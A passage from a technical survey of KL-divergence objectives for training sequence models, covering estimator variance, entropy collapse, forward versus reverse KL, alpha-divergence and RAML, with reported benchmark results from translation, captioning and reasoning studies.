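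E_p[r] = p(B) · E_p[ r | y in B ] + ( 1 − p(B) ) · E_p[ r | y not in B ]

Here p(B) is the total probability that the model gives to the stored programs. If the memory is small, one can compute the first part exactly and sample only the second, which keeps the estimate unbiased and lowers its variance. To fill the memory, the researchers searched for new programs and kept a record of those already tried to avoid wasting samples on repeats.

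This solves the noise problem but leaves the gradient tiny. If the model gives the stored programs a total probability p(B) of 0.001, they get only a thousandth of the weight in the objective. Liang and colleagues therefore set a minimum for p(B) in the update. A minimum of 0.1 would multiply their weight by 100. This biases the gradient estimate until the model's own p(B) exceeds the minimum.

Some programs in the memory get the right answer for the wrong reason, such as computing 2 + 2 for "what is two times two". Maximum likelihood training on the memory would be simpler, but it would treat these programs as equal to correct ones. Liang and colleagues instead weight each program in the memory by the model's current probability, which favours programs that resemble solutions to other questions. The target is in effect the model's own distribution restricted to known successes, so it moves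 as the model trains. The method reached 46.3% accuracy on the WikiTableQuestions benchmark, up from a previous best of 43.7%. On WikiSQL it reached 74.9%, higher than several models trained on correct programs.

### Close to the target and far from it

The rare-reward example favours a fixed target because the model starts far from it. Huang and colleagues show that the order reverses when the model is close. Suppose the model already equals the target. Training on m samples from the target uses the average of ∇log p(y) over those samples. The average is zero in expectation, but its covariance is

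F/m,  where F = E_p[ ∇log p(y) ∇log p(y)ᵀ ]

F is the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the log probabilities of outputs change with the parameters. For two outputs with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and one adjustable log-odds, F is 0.09. A batch of 100 samples then gives a gradient of around ±0.03, even though the model already matches the target.

The reverse-KL estimator samples from the model and weights each sample by log( q(y)/p(y) ), as in on-policy distillation. When p = q, every weight is zero, so the estimate is zero for every batch. By continuity, this estimator also has the lower variance when p is close enough to q.

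This requires knowing the target's normalized probabilities, which the teacher provides in distillation. With an exponentiated-reward target, the constant Z is usually unknown, so a developer would weight samples by the penalized reward instead. When the model matches the target, the penalized reward is the same for every output, such as 0.905 in the first worked example. The gradient estimate is then 0.905 times the average gradient of the samples' log-probabilities, which is still noisy. Subtracting the batch's average penalized reward as a baseline removes this noise completely.

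When the model is far from the target, training on target samples can give less noisy gradients than reverse KL. Huang and colleagues consider a set of outputs that the model still produces but that have probability of only ε under the target. The weights on these outputs grow like log(1/ε), so the variance of the reverse-KL estimate grows with the square of log(1/ε). The variance of training on target samples stays bounded, so the ratio of the reverse-KL variance to this one can become arbitrarily large.

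A small calculation shows both regimes. The model gives outputs A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and the target gives B a lower probability. The numbers are for a single sample, and relative noise is the gradient's standard deviation divided by its average.

| Target's probability of B | Variance, target samples | Variance, model samples | Relative noise, target samples | Relative noise, model samples |
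|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | No average gradient | No average gradient |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | 0.002 | 2.3 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.065 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.9 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

Relative noise is a fairer comparison than variance, since the two estimators follow gradients of different sizes. The choice of measure matters most when the target favours an output that the model rarely produces. If an output has probability 0.5 under the target and 0.001 under the model, the variance is 0.25 with target samples and 0.04 with model samples. But the relative noise is 1 with target samples and 28 with model samples.

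Huang and colleagues tested both methods on distillation. The nearby teachers were copies of the student trained with 50, 100 or 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and the distant teacher was a separately trained model. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests.

| Teacher and student | Student before | Teacher | Trained on teacher's samples | Trained on own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
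| Nearby, 50 steps | 8.1 | 13.0 | 16.8 | 17.8 |
| Nearby, 100 steps | 8.1 | 17.8 | 19.8 | 20.8 |
| Nearby, 200 steps | 8.1 | 23.8 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| Distant, R1-Distill student | 53.6 | 72.3 | 72.9 | 72.0 |
| Distant, Qwen2.5-Math student | 15.3 | 72.3 | 47.5 | 3.2 |

The pattern fits the theory, but only the last row shows a large difference. The advantages with nearby teachers are at most 1 point, and each comes from a single run. Both students also outscored their teachers, so these scores measure something besides how well a student matches its teacher. Unreliable teacher predictions on the student's text may also have contributed to the collapse in the last row.

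### Noise that accumulates

When the target is fixed, a random step away from it has little lasting effect, because the expected gradient then points back toward the target. If the training procedure recomputes the target from the model, the target moves with the error, so the expected gradient doesn't correct it.

Huang and colleagues study this in its simplest form, where a model repeatedly trains on its own samples. This is the same as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for every output. The expected update is zero, so on average the parameters stay where they are. The entropy nevertheless falls on average if it is a concave function of the parameters along every possible update. A concave function curves downwards, so random steps in opposite directions lower its average value. If the curvature is at least μ, the expected drop in one step is at least

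μ η² Tr(F) / 2m

where η is the learning rate and Tr(F) is the sum of the diagonal entries of F. Larger batches and smaller steps slow the decline.

The mechanism is easiest to see in a model that only copies frequencies. The model starts with probabilities of 0.5 for A and B. In each round, it draws ten samples and adopts their proportions as its new probabilities. The expected chance that two samples differ falls by 10% each round, from 0.5 at the start to 0.06 after 20 rounds, even though neither output is better than the other.

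The concavity condition does not always hold. Entropy is always concave in the probabilities, as in this example, but not always in a network's parameters. With two outputs and one adjustable log-odds, it is concave only while neither output's probability exceeds about 0.82. Above that threshold, small random steps slightly raise the expected entropy. Huang and colleagues assume without proof that entropy is concave in a language model's parameters.

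In their experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base lost entropy over time, as predicted, when trained on its own answers to school mathematics problems, although some individual steps raised it. They then gave every answer a reward of −1, which lowers the probability of the most common answers and should make the model more varied. Most steps raised the entropy, but occasional large drops outweighed them. This counts against the usual explanation that entropy falls because training reinforces answers that are already likely. Choshen and colleagues had seen the effect in 2019, when a single policy gradient step with a constant reward lowered the average entropy of next-word distributions from 2.9 to 2.85.

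In reinforcement learning with real rewards, Huang and colleagues found that methods that reduce variance by subtracting a baseline also slowed the loss of entropy, while reaching a similar final reward. The theorem assumes plain gradient descent, but at least some of these runs used the AdamW optimizer, which rescales each update, so they are weaker evidence for it. Some of the entropy loss is harmless, because incorrect answers had several times the entropy of correct ones, so a model loses entropy just by becoming more accurate.

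Among the older methods with moving targets, the original form of posterior regularization should be free of sampling noise because it computes its averages exactly. In the sampled version by Zhang and colleagues, the likelihood term for the reference translations kept the model close to those translations, and Distral's entropy term has a similar restraining effect on its shared policy.

The effect is more likely in methods that refit the model to its own reweighted samples, such as reward-weighted regression. Two equally good outputs would keep their original ratio in every round if the fitting were exact, but with a finite sample the ratio drifts, and one output can disappear. It is hard to say how much this mattered in the original experiments, because repeated reweighting concentrates probability on the best outputs even without noise.

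## How much does the direction of the divergence matter?

When a model can't match its target exactly, the direction of the KL divergence affects which parts of the target it fits. A mode is a region of high probability, such as one good way to translate a sentence. Forward KL is large when the model rarely produces something that is likely under the target, so minimizing it spreads the model's probability over all the modes, which is usually called mode-covering. Reverse KL is large when the model often produces something that is unlikely under the target, so minimizing it can concentrate the model's probability on a single mode, which is usually called mode-seeking.

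### A model that cannot fit its target

Suppose an output is two tokens long, and the target gives AA and BB a probability of 0.49 each and AB and BA 0.01 each. This is the exponentiated-reward target with a uniform base, a temperature of about 0.26, and a reward of 1 when the tokens match and 0 when they differ. The model draws each token independently, choosing A with the same probability a both times.

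Under the target, an output contains one A and one B on average. The part of the forward KL that depends on the model is therefore −log a − log(1 − a), which is lowest at a = 0.5. The reverse KL is

0.71 + 7.78·a(1 − a) − 2h(a)

where h(a) is the entropy of one token. The middle term is the cost of producing mixed outputs. It outweighs the entropy so strongly that a = 0.5 is a local maximum, and the two minima are at 0.976 and 0.024.

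| | AA | BB | AB or BA | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Lowest forward KL (a = 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Lowest reverse KL (a = 0.976) | 0.953 | 0.001 | 0.047 | 2.96 | 0.67 |

The model with the lowest forward KL produces both good outputs equally often, but half of its outputs are bad. The second model is right 95% of the time but almost never produces BB. For a single translation, it is clearly better.

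*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves an exact version of this result. If the target is a mixture of non-overlapping modes and the model can only copy one of them, the reverse KL is −log of that mode's share of the target, so it is lowest when the model copies the largest mode. Leaving out the other modes still keeps the reverse KL above zero (0.71 for a model that always produces AA), so a model that could cover them would do better.

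Lower temperatures make the contrast sharper. Dymetman points out that when rewards are 0 or 1 and the temperature reaches zero, the reverse KL is infinite for any model that ever fails. In this example, only "always A" and "always B" would have a finite reverse KL. The forward KL stays finite, and its minimum is still at a = 0.5.

### What a flexible model changes

A sequence model can make the second token depend on the first. If it starts with A or B equally often and repeats the first token 98% of the time, it matches the target exactly, and both divergences are zero. GX-Chen and colleagues make this point in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, where they fitted two kinds of model to a target with several peaks. When they used a Gaussian, which has only one peak, they saw the usual contrast between the two directions. When the model had a separate probability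 for every value, both directions came close to matching the whole target.

The path to the optimum still differs. Suppose a flexible model with one adjustable score per output has drifted to probabilities of 0.9799 for AA, 0.0001 for BB and 0.01 for each mixed output. Minimizing forward KL raises BB's score with a gradient of 0.49. The reverse KL gradient is proportional to the model's probability of BB, so it is 0.0009, over 500 times smaller. Both directions eventually lead back to the target, but real training might stop long before reverse KL reaches it.

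The two directions also differ in how easy they are to optimize. In a log-linear model, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features, forward KL to a fixed target is convex in the parameters, so every local minimum is a global minimum. Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans (2016), in *Improving Policy Gradient by Exploring Under-appreciated Rewards*, note that the entropy-regularized reward lacks this property even in this simple model.

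### Combining powers of the two distributions

One way to get some of the benefits of both directions is a divergence that lies between them. Koyamada, Kikuchi and colleagues (2018), in *Alpha-Divergence Bridges Maximum Likelihood and Reinforcement Learning in Neural Sequence Generation*, used the α-divergence:

D_α(p‖q) = ( 1 − Σ_y p(y)^α q(y)^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) )

It approaches forward KL as α goes to 0 and reverse KL as α goes to 1. In between, its gradient weights each output's log-probability gradient in proportion to p(y)^α q(y)^(1−α), so an output gets a large weight only if it is reasonably likely under both the model and the target. In the example with independent tokens, the best model gives A and B equal odds until α reaches about 0.61, and favours one of them at higher values.

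Koyamada and colleagues tested this on German–English translation with about 153,000 sentence pairs. They randomly replaced up to a quarter of the words in each reference and weighted the altered sentences by the formula above. Their method differed from RAML only in these weights. The scores are average BLEU, with standard deviations over five runs for the fixed settings.

| Training | Beam search, width 10 | Greedy decoding |
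|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 28.15 ± 0.16 | 27.59 ± 0.18 |
| RAML | 28.44 ± 0.13 | 27.74 ± 0.06 |
| α = 0.3 | 28.51 ± 0.10 | 27.92 ± 0.10 |
| α = 0.4 | 28.65 ± 0.06 | 28.05 ± 0.07 |
| α = 0.5 | 28.52 ± 0.10 | 28.01 ± 0.16 |
| α raised gradually to 0.3 | 28.60 ± 0.09 | 27.99 ± 0.11 |

With beam search, the best of ten values of α compared on the test set beat RAML by 0.21. The gain is probably real but small. In an earlier workshop paper, *Neural Sequence Model Training via α-divergence Minimization* (2017), the same researchers found a gain of 0.14 over RAML at α = 0.5. At α = 0.7, the score was 28.25, no better than maximum likelihood's 28.26.

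In the 2018 experiments, high fixed values of α did worse than both baselines. Koyamada and colleagues attribute this to weights that depend on a poorly trained model early on, and raising α gradually from zero helped at the higher values. Normalizing the weights across each batch of 128 examples may also have contributed. Long sentences usually have far lower probabilities than short ones, so a high α could give a few short sentences most of the weight.

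### Softmax policy gradient

Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, wanted to train on a reward without first training by maximum likelihood. They replaced the expected reward with

log E_p[ exp( r(y) ) ]

whose gradient is E_q[∇log p(y)], with q(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)). Each update is thus a forward-KL step towards an exponentiated-reward target whose base is the current model. Samples from this target have higher rewards than the model's own outputs, and are closer to what the model would write than randomly edited references are.

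Although each step uses forward KL, the method doesn't preserve several modes in the long run. The target moves with the model, as in Dayan and Hinton's procedure, and the objective is highest when all the probability is on the best outputs. Before that point, the objective can rank models differently from expected reward. A model that always earns 0.6 has an objective value of 0.6, while one that earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has a value of 0.62, despite its lower average reward of 0.5.

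Sampling from q exactly is infeasible, so Ding and Soricut build each output token by token. They weight the model's probability for each token by the exponentiated change in reward that the token causes. This weighting ignores the soft value of what could follow. They also multiply each change in reward by either 0 or a very large number, chosen at random, because rewards and log probabilities are on different scales. As a result, they sample some tokens from the model alone and choose the others almost entirely by reward.

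In Ding and Soricut's example, the reference is "a man is sitting in the park", and the model has replaced "sitting" with "in". The next label is "the", because that adds the most reward. Scheduled sampling would teach the model to repeat "in". They report significantly better results than maximum likelihood on headline generation and image captioning. But these runs used the switching scheme, so better labels after a mistake may explain much of the gain.

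### Finding outputs that the model underrates

Nachum, Norouzi and Schuurmans added a forward-KL term to the policy gradient to help it find rare successes. Their method, under-appreciated reward exploration (UREX), maximizes

E_p[ r(y) ] + τ E_q[ log p(y) ],  with q(y) ∝ exp( r(y)/τ )

The second term is RAML's objective. Their tasks have no reference output to edit, so they estimate this term from the model's own samples, with importance weights proportional to exp(r(y)/τ)/p(y). If two sampled outputs have the same reward and one is 100 times rarer, the rarer one gets 100 times the weight.

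The forward-KL term alone often failed early in training, when the weights varied too much. One reason is that a rare failure can outweigh a common success. With rewards of 0 and 1 and τ = 0.1, this happens when the failure is more than about 22,000 times rarer than the success, which can easily happen with long outputs. Adding the expected reward stabilized training. The researchers also tried an entropy term, but got better results without it.

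The combined objective has a different optimum, which follows from setting its derivative equal for all outputs:

p(y) = τ q(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

where Λ makes the probabilities sum to one. With rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and τ = 0.5, as in the first worked example with a uniform base, the failed output's share falls from 6% under q to 2%. UREX therefore improves exploration during training while aiming for a more concentrated final model.

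On tasks such as reversing and adding sequences of digits, UREX did significantly better than an entropy-regularized policy gradient and one-step Q-learning, especially on the harder tasks. It learned to add numbers from rewards alone, and in two of five runs the model correctly added 2,000-digit numbers after training on numbers of at most 33 digits. This is good evidence that a forward-KL term can help find successful outputs, though the weights can only raise the probability of outputs that the model has sampled.

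The same limitation applies to *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), which calls forward KL the ideal but intractable objective. It compares the model with the target only within a group of sampled outputs. It also replaces forward KL with a squared error, because forward KL's gradient can become arbitrarily large when the model gives a sample very little probability.

*Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal et al., 2019) first uses the mode-covering direction to collect many different successful outputs, then the mode-seeking direction to train the final model. This order suits tasks such as writing programs to answer questions, where some programs get the right answer by accident. Covering all the successful programs helps with the search, but the final model should drop the accidental ones. Choosing a direction doesn't by itself separate accidental programs from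 correct ones, so the method uses an additional learned reward to do this.

### One framework for several methods

Tan and colleagues put maximum likelihood, RAML and softmax policy gradient into one objective. It has a separate distribution q, which serves as the target, and maximizes

E_q[ r(y) ] − α KL(q‖p) + β H(q)

This α is the weight of a penalty and isn't the exponent in the α-divergence. As in expectation maximization, training alternates between two steps. The first finds the best target for the current model,

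q(y) ∝ exp( ( α log p(y) + r(y) ) / (α + β) )

and the second fits the model to q by maximum likelihood.

| Method | Reward | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 for an exact copy of the reference, minus infinity otherwise | Near 0 | 1 |
| Maximum likelihood on randomly altered references | Finite for the altered versions, minus infinity otherwise | Near 0 | 1 |
| RAML | Task score, such as BLEU | Near 0 | τ |
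| Softmax policy gradient | Task score | 1 | 0 |

The sample weights of Koyamada and colleagues also fit this form if β is the temperature of their target. An exponent of 0.4 at a temperature of 1 corresponds to a penalty weight of 0.67. The fitting step uses forward KL in every case, so the methods differ in how much their target depends on the current model.

Like Distral's entropy term, a positive β keeps repeated rounds from moving all the probability to the best outputs. If the model can fit q exactly in each round, the rounds converge to the exponentiated-reward target with a uniform base and temperature β, whatever the value of α. A larger α only keeps each round's target closer to the current model.

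Tan and colleagues used the framework to design an annealing method that starts near maximum likelihood and gradually gives the task score and the model more influence. In practice, they choose at random whether each token comes from the reference, the reward or the model, much like Ding and Soricut's switching scheme. The results below are averages over five runs. Self-critical training is a policy-gradient method that uses the reward of the model's own greedy output as its baseline.

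| Training | Translation, BLEU | Summarization, ROUGE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 31.99 ± 0.17 | 16.39 ± 0.16 |
| Scheduled sampling | 32.13 ± 0.14 | 16.79 ± 0.22 |
| Self-critical training | 32.23 ± 0.15 | 16.84 ± 0.26 |
| RAML | 32.51 ± 0.37 | 16.69 ± 0.20 |
| Annealing | 33.35 ± 0.08 | 16.99 ± 0.17 |

In translation, annealing gained 1.36 BLEU over maximum likelihood and 0.84 over RAML, well beyond the variation between runs. In summarization, its lead over self-critical training is within the variation between runs. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the gradual schedule from the effect of mixing three sources of tokens. It would have helped to include comparisons with the same mixture held fixed and with softmax policy gradient, which is missing from the table.

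### Does the direction explain lost diversity?

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers often makes language models more accurate on the first attempt but less likely to find a correct answer over many attempts. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this loss of diversity to the usual reverse-KL penalty. In its experiments, models trained with a reverse-KL penalty produced solutions in a single style, while those trained with a forward-KL penalty used several. Models trained with the reverse-KL penalty, or with no penalty, also became less likely to succeed over many attempts and lost earlier skills.

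GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the strength of the penalty and the scale of the rewards matter more than its direction. Part of their argument is that the direction of the penalty isn't the direction of the divergence from the target. With a reverse penalty, the two coincide. With a forward penalty, KL(p₀‖p), they proved that the gradient is generally not a forward-KL gradient towards any fixed target. The optimum also has a different form:

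p(y) = τ p₀(y) / ( Λ − r(y) )

This is UREX's optimum with p₀ in place of q. The two penalties lead to similar results in the first worked example, which has base probabilities of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2, rewards of 1, 1 and 0, and τ = 0.5.

| Penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Forward KL | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

A remains 7 times as likely as B in both rows, so switching to a forward penalty doesn't restore a rare but equally good answer. When rewards differ, the strength of the penalty can determine which mode is more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a common mode with a reward of 0.75 and a rarer one with a reward of 1. The formula for the reverse penalty predicts that the preference switches at τ ≈ 0.132, and in their simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

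The direction can still matter a great deal when the penalty's strength, τ, is fixed. Take two outputs with base probabilities of 0.5 and rewards of 1 and 0.99. At τ = 0.001, the optimum with a reverse penalty makes the first output 22,000 times as likely as the second, while the optimum with a forward penalty makes it only 20 times as likely. Raising τ to about 0.0033 would bring the reverse penalty's ratio down to 20 as well, so a developer can compensate by changing the strength. But an experiment that changes only the direction also changes how concentrated the optimum is. The ICLR 2026 version of the paper says, more cautiously, that the penalty affects both the target and the divergence that training minimizes.

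*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) concludes that neither the reverse nor the forward divergence penalty preserves different strategies. It finds that the reverse penalty leads to an exponentiated-reward distribution and that the forward penalty is vulnerable to excessive rewards.

To test their theory on a language model, GX-Chen and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random number, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. With ordinary KL penalties, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already preferred. The theory only partly predicts this result. Equal rewards should preserve the original ratio between 1 and 2, so a complete collapse follows from the target distribution only if the original model almost never answered 2. Runs that collapsed to 2 would contradict the theory. Sampling noise that accumulates during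 training seems a likely cause of at least some of the collapse.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* also argues that collapse comes from how training on expected reward changes probabilities, and that poor exploration only partly explains it. Its remedy scales by inverse probability, which is similar to UREX's weights.

GX-Chen and colleagues changed the target instead. They raised the reward of each good but rare output y by τ log( p₀(z)/p₀(y) ), where z is a good output common under the base. In the worked example, B's reward would rise from 1 to 1.97, and the target would give A and B a probability of 0.49 each. Many runs on the number task then produced 1 and 2 about equally often, with either direction of penalty. On creative questions, the number of distinct kinds of answer rose from 3.88 with a standard policy gradient to 4.14 with a reverse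 penalty and 4.62 with a forward one. The standard errors are about 0.25, so the difference between the two directions could be due to chance. A separate measure of diversity in meaning didn't improve.

The argument about the optimum is convincing, but the older view may still be right about training that stops early. A forward penalty uses outputs from the original model, so a style of solution that the current model has nearly stopped using still appears in the training data. *The Choice of Divergence* compares this to rehearsing earlier knowledge. A reverse penalty uses the current model's outputs, where that style rarely appears.

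Other comparisons have had mixed results. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) found that a reverse KL penalty worked better than a forward one for mathematical reasoning with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than was useful. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) found that forward KL worked clearly better. Its reference distribution was a rough modification of the current model, and this reference wasn't worth copying exactly. Forward KL only discouraged the model from dropping tokens that were plausible under the reference.

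Whether forward KL causes more or less forgetting than reverse KL also depends on the target. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how forward KL can cause more forgetting, while Li, Zhou and colleagues found the opposite. In the textbook's case, the target is data for a new task, and covering that data takes probability away from what the model learned before. Reverse KL can shift only the outputs that resemble the new task. In the experiments by Li, Zhou and colleagues, the forward KL is to the original model, so the distribution to cover already contains the old knowledge.

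## Were the gains due to the reward?

RAML and its relatives mostly improved translation by 0.3 to 1.5 BLEU. Their developers usually credited the reward, but the gains may have come from regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. RAML trains on altered references, and random alterations can regularize a model without any reward. One way to test this is to keep the method but remove all information about the task from the reward.

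### Noise and label smoothing as targets

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Data Noising as Smoothing in Neural Network Language Models*, trained models on text with randomly replaced words. In one scheme, each earlier word has a probability γ of giving way to a word drawn according to its overall frequency. For a model that looks only at the previous word, they showed that the prediction becomes

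(1 − γ) p(word | previous word) + γ p(word)

With γ = 0.1, a word that never follows the previous one in the data still gets a tenth of its overall frequency. Older language models that counted word sequences relied on this kind of smoothing. A more elaborate scheme gives more weight to replacements that follow many different words, so it rarely picks "Francisco", which almost always follows "San". On English–German translation, with 190,000 sentence pairs, the simple scheme raised BLEU from 24.6 to 25.5 and the elaborate one raised it to 26.0, a gain as large as most of the reward-based methods achieved.

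Tan and colleagues wrote this noise as an exponentiated-reward target. For an output of T words that differs from the reference in k of them, the reward is

r(y) = k log γ + (T − k) log(1 − γ) + Σ log u(y_t)

where u is a word's overall frequency and the sum covers the k changed words. At a temperature of 1, exponentiating r gives back the noise distribution. The same trick works for any distribution, with its own logarithm as the reward, so the fact that a method fits the formula isn't evidence that the reward is what makes it work.

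The formula also assumes that the model learns to predict the replaced words. In most of the schemes Xie and colleagues tested, the noise changes only the preceding words, and the model still predicts the original next word. *Induced Model Matching* (2024) argues that this kind of noise can be justified only in certain cases. *Variational Smoothing in Recurrent Neural Network Language Models* (2019) instead derives data noising as a form of Bayesian regularization.

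Label smoothing fits the formula more directly. At each position, it gives the correct token a target probability of 1 − ε and spreads ε evenly over the vocabulary. This is an exponentiated-reward target for a single token, with a reward of 1 for the correct token, 0 for any other, and a temperature of

τ = 1 / ln( (1 − ε)v/ε )

where v is the vocabulary size. For ε = 0.1 and 14,000 tokens, τ is about 0.085.

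RAML with Hamming distance is very close to both methods. Its target treats every position independently, so the token-level target that Dai and colleagues derived is the same after every prefix and matches the label-smoothing target. The remaining difference is that RAML trains the model to predict each word from a prefix that contains the altered words, while label smoothing uses the correct prefix. In their best translation run, Norouzi and colleagues thus in effect replaced about 4% of the words at random. The reward contained nothing specific to translation, since it fell by the same amount whether "house" was replaced with "home" or with "seven".

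Their speech experiment can't separate the two explanations either. The phone error rate is an edit distance, so the task's own score and random editing lead to the same target.

### Noise in the input

Wang, Pham and colleagues (2018), in *SwitchOut*, chose the distribution over altered sentence pairs that maximizes the average similarity to the original pair plus τ times the entropy, which again gives an exponentiated target. RAML is the special case where any change to the input makes the similarity minus infinity. SwitchOut replaces random words on both sides, so a version that changes only the input is a useful comparison. The scores are median BLEU over four runs, or nine where SwitchOut was involved.

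| Training | English–German | German–English | English–Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 21.73 | 29.81 | 27.97 |
| Random words in the input | 22.78 | 29.94 | 28.67 |
| Random words in the output (RAML) | 22.83 | 30.66 | 28.88 |
| Both | 23.13 | 30.98 | 29.09 |

The second row adds noise to the input, which the model never predicts, so a reward for outputs can't explain its gain. Input noise gained 0.63 BLEU on average and RAML 0.95. The two gains were equally large only for English–German, though Wang and colleagues describe them as equal. Adding SwitchOut to RAML helped most on test sentences unlike any in the training data, as one would expect from a regularizer.

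Not all noise helped, since word dropout, which blanks out random input words, lowered the English–German score by 1.10. RAML's gain also depended on what else was in the training data. After the researchers added machine-translated sentence pairs, RAML lowered BLEU from 21.82 to 21.53 without SwitchOut but raised it from 22.93 to 23.76 with it. Later work treats SwitchOut as ordinary data augmentation. *From Scarcity to Efficiency* (2025), for example, applies it to translation for African languages.

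### Task-based and task-blind rewards

Elbayad, Besacier and Verbeek (2018) made the most direct comparison in *Token-level and sequence-level loss smoothing for RNN language models*. They trained with Hamming distance as the reward and then with BLEU, using importance weights as Pal did. They also tried drawing replacement words only from references in the same training batch.

| Training | English–French | German–English |
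|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 30.03 | 27.55 |
| Hamming distance, words from the full vocabulary | 30.85 | 27.98 |
| Hamming distance, words from the batch | 31.18 | 28.54 |
| BLEU, words from the batch | 31.29 | 28.56 |

Using BLEU as the reward accounts for 0.11 and 0.02 of the total gains of 1.26 and 1.01 points. Choosing more plausible replacement words accounts for more, 0.33 and 0.56. In the exponentiated-reward target, this choice changes the base distribution so that rare words no longer get the same weight as common ones.

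Captioning gave a similar result. The task-based reward was CIDEr, which compares a caption with all five references, while Hamming distance used just one. Elbayad and colleagues report 18 pairs of models that differ only in the reward. Training on CIDEr gave the higher CIDEr score in 11 of them, with an average advantage of 0.25 points on scores of around 100. This is weak support for their conclusion that the task-based reward worked better.

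It is also a weak test of the reward. The importance weights for a sentence add up to 1, so with a single sample the weight is always 1 and BLEU has no effect. With a few samples, the effect may still be small. The earlier comparisons by Ma and colleagues and by Pal also differed on which of the two rewards was better.

In the same experiments, training to continue from altered words seems to have helped only the weaker of two captioning models. To save time, Elbayad and colleagues also tried a "lazy" version that scores the altered words as if all the preceding words were correct. With Hamming distance and the full vocabulary, this is label smoothing, apart from sampling noise. For a model without attention, CIDEr was 93.59 with maximum likelihood, 94.26 with the lazy version and 96.37 with the full one. For a better model with attention, the scores were 101.63, 101.58 and 101.25.

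### A constant reward in place of BLEU

Choshen and colleagues ran a similar test on the policy gradient. They further trained a German–English Transformer on sentences from the same dataset. For each word the model sampled, they estimated the reward by completing the sentence several times and averaging the BLEU scores. This raised test BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, BLEU rose to 30.72.

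A constant reward can't teach the model which translations are better, so Choshen and colleagues attribute the gain to a "peakiness effect", in which training makes words that were already likely even more likely. The average entropy of the next-word distribution fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after training with the policy gradient. They cite earlier work in which just sharpening a model's distribution gave improvements similar to those from adversarial training. They also found that subtracting a baseline to make the average reward zero stopped the model from learning, although subtracting a baseline normally speeds up training.

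Kiegeland and Kreutzer replied in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained two models on transcripts of talks, with BLEU as the reward. One had already been trained on the same transcripts, and the other on data from a translation competition. The scores are BLEU with beam search, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Already trained on the talks | Trained on other text |
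|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 ± 0.01 | 20.35 ± 0.00 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 ± 0.04 | 22.62 ± 0.56 |
| Policy gradient with an average-reward baseline | 34.40 ± 0.03 | 24.53 ± 0.26 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 ± 0.05 | 27.08 ± 0.09 |
| Maximum likelihood on the references | Not reported | 29.38 ± 0.09 |

In the second column, the reward clearly matters. Minimum risk training improved the model three quarters as much as training on the references did, without showing it any reference. Sharpening alone didn't improve this model. The constant reward raised the average probability of the most likely word by 115%, more than any real reward did, but produced no improvement.

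The first column is less conclusive. The constant reward hardly sharpened the distribution there (the same measure rose by 1%, compared with 25% for the plain policy gradient), so that run doesn't test whether sharpening raises BLEU. Greedy decoding provides better evidence. Sharpening can't alter a greedy translation if it leaves the most probable word at each step unchanged. The policy gradient with a baseline raised the greedy score from 33.49 to 34.20, so it must have changed which word was most probable at some steps.

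The two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do. Choshen and colleagues trained on data their model had already learned from, where a BLEU score against the same references adds little. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found small gains in that setting, at most about 0.5 BLEU, and they suggest that this explains the success of the constant reward. The results for the constant reward still differ, with a gain of 0.41 points in one study and 0.01 in the other. Differences in learning rate and stopping rule may be responsible, but neither study tested this.

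### Stronger baselines

*Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2017) tested label smoothing and reward training on the same German–English model. Over five runs, maximum likelihood averaged 31.78 BLEU, label smoothing 32.23, and minimum risk training combined with label smoothing 32.84. Label smoothing alone accounts for 0.45 of the 1.06-point gain. Four other sequence-level losses scored between 32.55 and 32.71, so the choice of loss made little difference.

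The remaining 0.61 points are hard to explain as regularization of the same kind. In a related test, minimum risk training added 0.64 points when it started from a model trained with label smoothing, but only 0.33 when it started from plain maximum likelihood. If the reward had only regularized the model, it should have added less to a model that already had a regularizer. Edunov and colleagues think a less sharp distribution is a better starting point, whereas one would expect the opposite if sharpening caused the gains.

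*A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) applied the policy gradient to Transformers with much larger datasets and averaged results over at least five runs. When mixed with maximum likelihood, the policy gradient raised BLEU by 0.46 on English–German, 0.51 on English–Chinese and 0.75 on Chinese–English. Subtracting a learned baseline made no difference. Together, the two studies show how the gain depends on the starting model.

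| Starting model | BLEU before | Gain from reward training |
|---|---|---|
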